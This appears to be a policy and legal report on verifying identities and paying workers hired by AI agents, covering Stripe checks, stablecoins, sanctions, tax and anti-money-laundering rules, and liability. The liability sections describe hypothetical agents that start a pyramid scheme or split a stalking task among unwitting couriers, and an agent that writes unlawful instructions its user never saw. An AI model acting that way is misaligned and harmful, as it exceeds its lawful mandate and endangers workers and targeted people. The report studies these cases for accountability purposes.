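Stripe tightened its European checks between November 2025 and October 2026. Stripe says the new rules cover only accounts that can take card payments, in 33 countries including the UK. An account that only receives payouts may therefore face different requirements. Stripe first tries to confirm the worker's details automatically. If this fails, the worker can correct them, take a selfie with an ID document, or upload one document that proves identity and another that proves a home address. In some cases, the worker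 can instead provide a national identity number, according to Stripe's *Upcoming requirements updates*, which lists schemes in ten countries.

#### When the check fails

The platform receives an error code that describes the problem, such as an expired passport or a name that doesn't match. According to Stripe's *Handle verification with the API*, a black-and-white copy of a document can fail, and a second upload of the same file will fail. Proof of address must date from the past six months, and a private mailbox doesn't count as an address.

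If a worker misses the deadline, Stripe usually disables payouts. It may also reject an account for suspected fraud, incomplete verification or a match with a list of prohibited people. Stripe investigates a possible match before rejecting the account, which matters for workers who share a name with someone on the list. Some decisions can be appealed.

Many failures are easier to fix. In Europe, payouts to an account resume once the missing information arrives. Stripe's *Additional verifications* warns platforms that automated checks can reject valid users and advises them to have a person review these cases. A wrongly rejected worker therefore depends on the platform to provide that review.

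#### Where workers can receive money

Stripe's coverage depends on the product and the payer's location. Stripe's *Cross-border payouts* describes a service for US platforms. Workers abroad must accept a recipient agreement. Payouts to some countries are still in preview, and Stripe can pause these payouts without notice.

Stripe's *Global Payouts* advertises a separate product with wider coverage, offering payments to more than 160 markets by bank transfer, debit card or crypto wallet. In early December 2026, the product was generally available only to businesses in the US and UK. According to Stripe's *Create recipients*, the recipient can enter their details in a form that Stripe hosts, or the paying business can collect and submit them. Both methods also work through the API, so an agent with access to its company's Stripe account could handle a worker's personal information itself.

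### From a stablecoin to a bank account

A worker can receive stablecoins after passing a full identity check. In late November 2026, Stripe's *Stablecoin payouts for Connect* described a private preview in which US platforms pay in dollars and Stripe sends USDC to the worker's own wallet. The preview covers individuals and sole proprietors in 67 countries, including Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines, but not India, Nigeria, Germany or the UK. It also excludes residents of New York and Hawaii.

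When an agent sends 40 USDC directly from its own wallet, the off-ramp may be the first company to ask the courier for a name. An exchange that identifies its customers typically asks for a name, date of birth, address and identity document before it pays out to a bank account. It may also ask where the tokens came from. The courier could say that someone paid 40 USDC for delivering a parcel, and show the task description and the wallet address that sent the tokens, but might not know who sent them.

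The timing is worse for the worker than with Stripe's upfront registration, because the exchange may reject the courier's documents after the courier has delivered the parcel and the escrow has closed. The courier would still own the 40 USDC but couldn't convert it to ordinary currency there.

#### Wallet screening

Exchanges also check the wallets that send them money. The simplest method is to compare an address with official sanctions lists. The US Treasury has included crypto addresses in its list since 2018. Specialist companies also estimate which other wallets belong to the same owner, or how much of a wallet's money came from thefts and sanctioned services.

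An exact match with an official list is strong evidence about the address, while a link through several transfers is much weaker evidence. If the agent's USDC once passed through a thief's wallet, a cautious exchange might delay the courier's sale even though the courier couldn't have known. A wallet that passes these checks may still belong to someone no company has identified.

Unsolicited tokens can cause the same problem, because automatic screening can penalise somebody for receiving them. After the US Treasury sanctioned the crypto-mixing service Tornado Cash in August 2022, somebody used it to send small amounts of ether to well-known people. The lending service Aave's website then blocked some of the recipients. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

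#### Freezing

A stablecoin's issuer has more power than an exchange. Circle can add an address to a blocklist in USDC's smart contract, after which the address can't send or receive USDC, though the tokens remain visible in the wallet. In 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses. Tether, which issues USDT, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else, such as the victim of a theft.

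If Circle blocks the agent's wallet after the courier has received the money, the courier can still spend it. With escrow, however, a task contract may hold many customers' USDC at one address, so freezing that address would stop payment to every worker waiting for money from it.

### Tax forms as identity checks

Tax rules can require a worker's legal name even when the payment system doesn't. In the United States, a business that hires an independent contractor normally asks for a Form W-9, which contains the worker's name, address and tax number. The business reports the payments to the tax authority if they total at least $2,000 in a year, up from $600 for payments made before 2026. A courier paid $40 per parcel would reach that threshold on the fiftieth job. If the worker hasn't provided a tax number, the payer may have to withhold 24% of reportable payments.

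Different rules and thresholds apply when the money goes through a payment company. Stripe's *Account capabilities and configurations* notes that some US platforms must file tax forms themselves and need extra information from the people they pay.

In the European Union, a directive known as DAC7 requires online platforms to collect a worker's name, address, date of birth and usually a tax number, and to report the worker's income each year. It also applies to many platforms outside the EU that have workers there. The exemption for people who sell only a few goods doesn't cover personal services, so a single €35 errand can trigger these requirements. If a worker still hasn't supplied the information after two reminders and at least 60 days, the platform must close the account or withhold payment.

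DAC7 covers payment "in any form", so paying in USDC doesn't remove the duty. It is unknown whether the small agent marketplaces comply. KlawWorker, for example, asks workers for accurate registration information in its terms, which do not mention tax.

These rules work only if an identifiable business reports the payment. When an unidentified operator's agent pays a worker from its own wallet, the worker may have nobody to send a W-9 to, and there may be no platform to file a report. The worker still owes any tax due and may have only a transaction record to show where the income came from.

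### Cleared for payment, not for the task

A payment processor wants to know who it is paying and whether it may legally pay them. A valid passport and a clean sanctions search don't show a parent hiring a babysitter whether the person has experience with children or has ever been convicted of violence.

Stripe suggests that marketplaces for in-person services require a photo ID and a matching selfie before workers meet customers. This optional check was available by invitation only. It would help customers confirm that the person at the door is the one who registered, and help the police find that person after a crime, but it doesn't assess whether customers should let the person in.

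KlawWorker requires its highest tier for "high-value or sensitive tasks", but its terms define this tier as a full identity check, without a search of criminal records. An agent might treat the tier as evidence of good character, particularly if the marketplace offers no better filter.

A criminal background check is closer to what the customer needs. A screening company searches court records and other registers for the worker's name and date of birth, usually with the worker's consent. These searches can miss offences in another country or return the records of someone else with the same name. They are also weak evidence of competence, so a customer who needs an electrician should ask for a licence as well. If the worker will be handling a parcel worth $500, references or insurance may be more useful than a background check or a licence.

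This screening doesn't address the safety concerns that workers have too when they go to a stranger's address. Stripe might have a courier's passport, selfie and home address while the courier knows the customer only as "Claude". To protect the worker, the platform would need to identify the customer, check the address or at least keep a record that someone could use if the worker didn't return.

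### Fraud, exclusion and stored documents

The case for screening workers is that it makes a false identity more expensive. Mehta and Deshkumar saw an offer on RentAHuman of $150 for each verified financial account, which gives a rough idea of the price. Someone collecting 500 rewards of $1 won't pay that much for each identity, but a money launderer moving thousands of dollars might. People applied for the offer, so some are evidently willing to sell access to accounts in their own names despite identity checks.

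Checks can also help after a fraud by giving investigators a name to start from. How much fraud they prevent among people hired by agents is unknown. None of the marketplaces built for agents has published fraud rates from before and after it introduced a check.

The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official ID and that 1.3 billion adults lack an account with a bank or mobile money provider. Not all of them want online work, but those who do can't use a service that requires both. Stripe's address rules could also exclude someone who has a valid passport but no fixed home. These workers can be paid in stablecoins, but they may have trouble converting them to cash.

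Workers who do have documents risk having the information they submit stolen. In May 2025, the exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support contractors to copy information about almost 70,000 customers, including images of government IDs. Workers can't change their date of birth or face the way they can change a stolen password.

The risk increases with the number of companies that hold the documents. Stripe's optional ID check lets platforms view the images and the information extracted from them. A small marketplace may have little need for this information and may not be able to protect it. KlawWorker says it encrypts the information and shows agents only whether a worker has passed. That is better for a $40 job, because the agent doesn't need a copy of the worker's passport to decide whether to hire them.

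## Legal duties to identify payers and recipients

Anti-money-laundering law requires businesses that hold or move other people's money to identify their own customers. Someone paying a courier does not have to show the courier an ID. A single payment may pass through several of these businesses or none.

### When a US platform becomes a money transmitter

In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) regulates money transmitters, which are businesses that accept money or a substitute for it from one person and pass it to another person or place. Cryptocurrency counts as a substitute, and there is no minimum amount. Money transmitters must register with FinCEN, report suspicious transactions and run a compliance programme that includes verifying customers' identities. Most states also require a licence.

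A task platform that takes $44 from a customer and passes $40 to a worker seems to fit this definition, but two exemptions may apply:

- **Payment processing:** the business handles payment for goods or services under an agreement with the seller, using a settlement system that admits only regulated financial institutions. Card networks can meet this condition. A public blockchain can't, because anyone may use it.
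- **Money movement as part of another service:** the business moves money only because this is integral to something else it provides. In a 2014 ruling, FinCEN applied this exemption to a company that offered escrow for internet sales.

A task marketplace could argue that its escrow is also integral to its service. The argument is weaker if customers can deposit money and withdraw it to any address without hiring anybody. Many platforms reduce the legal risk by having a licensed processor hold the money.

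### Wallets and software

FinCEN explained how these rules apply to crypto in guidance issued on May 9, 2019. For wallets, how the rules apply depends on who owns the crypto, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether an intermediary has total independent control over the value.

Under FinCEN's rules, a company that provides "hosted" (custodial) wallets is a money transmitter, but someone who pays for goods or services on their own behalf from an "unhosted" (self-custodial) wallet is not. An operator whose agent pays a courier this way therefore has no duty under these rules to identify the courier, and no wallet company has a duty to identify the operator.

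A company that uses software to accept and transmit other people's money is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies the software is not. Nor is a website that only lists offers and leaves the parties to settle elsewhere. When an automated program accepts and transmits value, the guidance says that the program, its owners or operators, or both may count as money transmitters. It doesn't explain how a program without an owner would register or identify anyone.

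### The $3,000 rule

When a money transmitter sends $3,000 or more, it must keep records of the transfer. Under the travel rule, it must also pass information to the next financial institution, including the payer's name and address, the amount, the date and any details it has about the recipient.

The threshold applies to each transfer, so an agent could pay for 75 separate $40 errands, a total of $3,000, without any single payment reaching it. A transmitter that sends $3,000 to a worker's self-custodial wallet must keep its own records, but there is no receiving institution to which it can send the information.

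Even for payments below $3,000, a money transmitter's compliance programme must cover customer identification, with checks that reflect the risks of its business.

### What the GENIUS Act requires of stablecoin issuers

The GENIUS Act, signed on July 18, 2025, created a federal framework for companies that issue payment stablecoins. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) lists three kinds of permitted US issuer: approved subsidiaries of insured banks or similar institutions, issuers approved by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and issuers approved by a state. Foreign issuers can register separately.

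The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued its final GENIUS Act rule on October 21, 2026. The rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption, but the OCC left anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties to a separate rulemaking (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*).

That separate rulemaking began in April, when FinCEN and OFAC (2026) proposed to treat permitted issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law. OFAC, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, administers US sanctions. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* adds that issuers would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law.

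Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that regulators limited a proposed customer identification duty to issuers' direct customers and preliminarily rejected "global" customer due diligence as unfeasible. Under that proposal, an issuer would not have to identify everyone who uses its token. A separate proposal would apply compliance duties more broadly, from issuance through activity on the secondary market, where people trade or spend tokens that someone else obtained from the issuer, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

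The two proposals are compatible because an issuer can freeze tokens without knowing who holds them. Circle would have to identify a company that buys USDC directly from it, but not an agent or a courier that later receives the same USDC.

| Date | Event | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2026 | FinCEN and OFAC issue the anti-money-laundering and sanctions proposal; comments close June 9 | Under final review at the White House |
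| June 18, 2026 | Sanneh reports the customer-identification proposal | Proposed; no final rule known |
| October 21, 2026 | OCC issues its rule for the issuers it supervises | Final |
| January 18, 2027 | The Act and the OCC rule take effect; issuing a payment stablecoin without authorisation becomes unlawful | Scheduled |
| July 18, 2028 | Exchanges and other service providers must stop dealing in non-compliant stablecoins | Scheduled |

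The last two dates come from Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Keely (2026), in *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*, reported on November 19 that the Treasury had sent its anti-money-laundering standards for approval. According to Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act*, the programme requirements in the April proposal would start 12 months after the final rule is published. If the Treasury kept this delay and published the rule in January 2027, the requirements would start in January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect.

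The 2028 restriction could affect workers before the identification rules do. If an agent pays in a stablecoin that doesn't comply, the worker may no longer be able to sell it at a US exchange.

### EU rules for crypto transfers

Since December 30, 2024, the European Union's Regulation 2023/1113 has required exchanges and other crypto-asset service providers to send information about the payer and recipient with crypto transfers of any size; there is no equivalent of the $3,000 threshold. The payer's information includes their name, their wallet address or account number, and further details such as a home address and identity document number. If an agent orders a €35 transfer from its operator's exchange account to a worker's account at another exchange, the operator's exchange must send the operator's name to the worker's exchange, which doesn't have to show it to the worker.

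If the worker uses a self-custodial wallet, the sending provider must still collect and keep the information. When the transfer exceeds €1,000, the provider must also assess whether its own customer controls the receiving wallet. The regulation doesn't apply to a transfer between two people that involves no service provider.

A broader anti-money-laundering regulation, 2024/1624, applies from July 10, 2027. It requires crypto providers to identify and verify customers even for one-off transactions below €1,000, and to carry out fuller due diligence from €1,000. It also bans providers from keeping anonymous crypto accounts. The ban doesn't cover companies that make self-custodial wallets, as long as they have no access to or control over the money.

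Under these rules, an agent could not lawfully open a custodial crypto account at an EU provider with only a display name. It could still create its own wallet, and the rules may mainly make it harder to anonymously fund that wallet from an exchange or cash out its balance.

For ordinary money, EU payment law exempts some commercial agents that act only for the payer or only for the recipient. A marketplace that holds money for both sides generally needs its own licence or a licensed processor.

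### The rules applied to three designs

#### A platform with a licensed processor

Suppose a parcel pickup is charged to an operator's card on a platform that uses Stripe. The bank that issued the card must identify the cardholder. Stripe must identify its own customers, and its requirements for connected accounts also apply to the worker. If the platform never takes control of the money, it usually has no separate duty to identify the payer under these rules.

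The card issuer has the duty to identify the payer, and it only has to know who holds the card. This is the legal basis of the indirect payer check, and it allows a platform to comply with the rules without knowing who its customer is.

#### A platform that holds crypto balances

If a platform holds an agent's USDC and later sends it to a worker, the platform is the party most likely to be legally required to identify the payer and recipient. In the United States, it would probably be a money transmitter unless it qualified for the exemption for money transfers that are integral to another service. In the EU, it would probably need authorisation as a crypto-asset service provider.

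Ceki's custodial wallets and RentHuman's USDT balances resemble this design. Whether US or EU rules cover either company depends on where it does business and on details of its service that are unclear from its public instructions. If the rules apply, a name and an email address would not be enough to verify a customer's identity in the EU, and relying on them would be hard to defend in the United States.

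#### A contract with no custodian

When an agent locks its own USDC in a smart contract and the contract pays the courier, no company clearly has a duty to identify the payer. The operator is spending its own money, and an evaluator who can only approve or refuse payment probably doesn't have the total independent control that FinCEN looks for.

These duties could change if someone can alter the escrow contract. In ERC-8183's sample code, an administrator can replace the contract, which might allow them to redirect the money it holds. That looks more like custody than Claw Earn's arrangement does, because Claw Earn says it can't withdraw the money. How a regulator would treat either arrangement is unknown.

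The prosecution of Roman Storm, a developer of the crypto-mixing service Tornado Cash, shows that software developers still face some legal risk. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and he asked the judge to overturn the verdict. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the claim that he should have registered. They argued instead that he had helped transmit money he knew came from crime. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of the risk to a developer who publishes an escrow contract for ordinary errands.

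| Design | Duty to identify the payer | Duty to identify the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed processor, card payment | Card issuer, for the cardholder | Processor, and the worker's bank |
| Platform holds crypto | Platform, unless an exemption applies | Platform if the worker has an account there; later the off-ramp |
| Contract with no custodian | No one clearly | Off-ramp, if the worker uses one |

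In the third design, an exchange that sells the operator its USDC has its own duty to identify the operator, but that duty covers only the sale and ends well before the errand.

### Sanctions apply without knowledge

Under sanctions law, US persons generally may not deal with anyone on OFAC's list of blocked people and companies, and embargoes restrict many dealings with places such as Iran. Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalise a payer who didn't know that the recipient was on the list. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum civil penalty in 2025 was $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater, so a prohibited $40 payment could lead to a penalty of up to $377,700.

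OFAC considers the circumstances of a violation and is unlikely to impose anything near the maximum penalty for an honest $40 mistake. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. But the operator remains civilly liable even if it did not know about the violation and its AI agent chose the worker.

In 2021, the crypto payment company BitPay agreed to pay $507,375 to settle a case over 2,102 transactions involving buyers who appeared to be in sanctioned places. BitPay had screened its direct customers, the merchants, but hadn't used the location information it had about their buyers. A task platform could make the same mistake by relying on Stripe to check workers while ignoring IP addresses that show where an agent's operator is.

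Workers face this risk too. A US courier who accepts tokens from a sanctioned operator has dealt with that operator, even if the task page showed only "Claude". The courier is much less able than a platform to discover this.

The EU's asset-freeze rules are more lenient. They prohibit making money available to a listed person, directly or indirectly, but generally don't hold people liable if they didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were doing so.

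Strict liability also gives US companies a reason to block whole countries instead of assessing each transaction. This may explain the message that JURIST's lawyer received when he registered from Iran, but the law may not have required RentAHuman to block him.

### Who answers for the task?

An identified payer may still deny responsibility for what an agent asked a worker to do. Joshua Krook examines this problem in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, mainly under UK law. Most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty mind, but an AI agent isn't a legal person, and the law doesn't recognise it as having a mind.

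Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent, "make me lots of money". The agent starts an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people on Fiverr to set up the company and organise meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee it, and the workers may not know the purpose of their jobs. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

Workers who don't know about the crime may be "innocent agents". The standard example is an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder. The doctrine moves responsibility up the chain to whoever planned the crime. If an AI agent planned it and nobody above the agent intended it, nobody up the chain is guilty under the doctrine.

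#### One outcome in twenty

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker in five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook finds clear liability in one, where a user deliberately orders a crime. In ten others, liability depends on facts such as knowledge or negligence, and in the remaining nine there is none.

The count exaggerates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the AI agent itself, which can't be liable in any scenario under current law. The other four concern the user and the developer when an agent goes beyond lawful instructions, the user whose identity is unknown, and the developer of one agent among many. A prosecutor also doesn't need to convict all four parties. If the user ordered the crime, the user can still be liable even though the agent isn't a legal person.

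If an anonymous person intended the crime, existing law would make them liable, but police would have to find them and prove their intent. A payer check would help police find them. Krook warns that the worker may be the only identifiable human in such a case, which gives law enforcement an incentive to look for a way to hold the worker responsible.

Parts of Krook's legal analysis are out of date. He writes that people who assist a crime generally become liable only if it goes ahead, but the Serious Crime Act 2007 made it an offence in England and Wales to encourage or assist a crime even if nobody commits it, which makes the gap smaller. He also relies on a 1985 case for the rule that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime can be enough for liability. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016 and held that foresight is only evidence of intent. A user who merely foresaw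 that an agent might commit another crime is therefore harder to convict than Krook suggests.

#### JURIST's harmless errands

JURIST's lawyer gives an example that doesn't involve a pyramid scheme. Someone asks an agent to learn a person's daily routine, and the agent divides the work among strangers. One confirms when the person leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third notes which car is parked outside. Each job looks harmless, and only the agent and its user have information about all of them.

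If the user wanted to stalk the person, the user's responsibility is fairly clear. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent given a broad, lawful goal writes an unlawful instruction that its user never saw. The lawyer argues that this gap in responsibility is new because earlier tools did not routinely produce instructions their operators couldn't foresee.

He also asks whether a worker might be an employee. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court classed Uber drivers as workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work tightly. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. Agents often give exact instructions, which could support a claim to employment. Someone who picked up a single parcel would still have a weak case, and to collect any wages after winning, they would need to know who the employer was.

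#### How far existing law already goes

Courts don't need to treat software as a person to hold its user responsible. US electronic-transactions laws recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make, even when no human reviews the deal, and attribute them to the person who uses the software. A leading American restatement of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An operator who deploys an agent to hire couriers is therefore the natural party to the contract, and a courier can claim the $40 from the operator.

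Civil claims can also succeed without proof that the operator intended the harm. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct did not cause the harm or that the harm was not foreseeable.

A platform isn't automatically responsible for every task an agent posts, but its legal position is weaker if it ignores reports of fraudulent tasks than if it never had reason to suspect them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often protects websites from civil liability for what users post, but it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions. EU law generally protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, provided they act quickly once they learn of it.

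Existing law therefore covers more than the "one in 20" figure suggests. It works best when the operator is known and either intended the task or should have foreseen the harm. Identifying operators would let the law cover more cases, but wouldn't establish the guilty mind required for a crime that an agent planned by itself.

Krook proposes, in part, strict liability, which doesn't require a guilty mind, for users and workers where the risks of agents are common knowledge. For users, he compares this to UK law on dangerous animals, under which a keeper can be liable without fault. Extending it to workers seems much harder to justify, because a courier has no control over the agent and often can't learn the purpose of the task.

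### Proposals to identify agents and operators

Several scholars have proposed giving every agent a unique ID. Krook objects that punishing an ID achieves little if its user can register another. He is more receptive to an academic proposal that would tie an agent's actions to a human with their own ID and group that person's agents into an "Algorithmic Corporation", which could make contracts and pay fines. He thinks this would still leave some gaps.

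Official work is less ambitious. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify their software agents and control what those agents may do. Comments closed on April 2. The paper is a step towards technical guidance and creates no legal duty. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents that also covers agents' identities, as well as human accountability.

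Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A courier might therefore learn that a message came from an agent without learning who operates the agent.

None of these measures requires an operator to identify themselves before an agent pays a worker. Visa's agent registration comes closer, but it is a voluntary private scheme.
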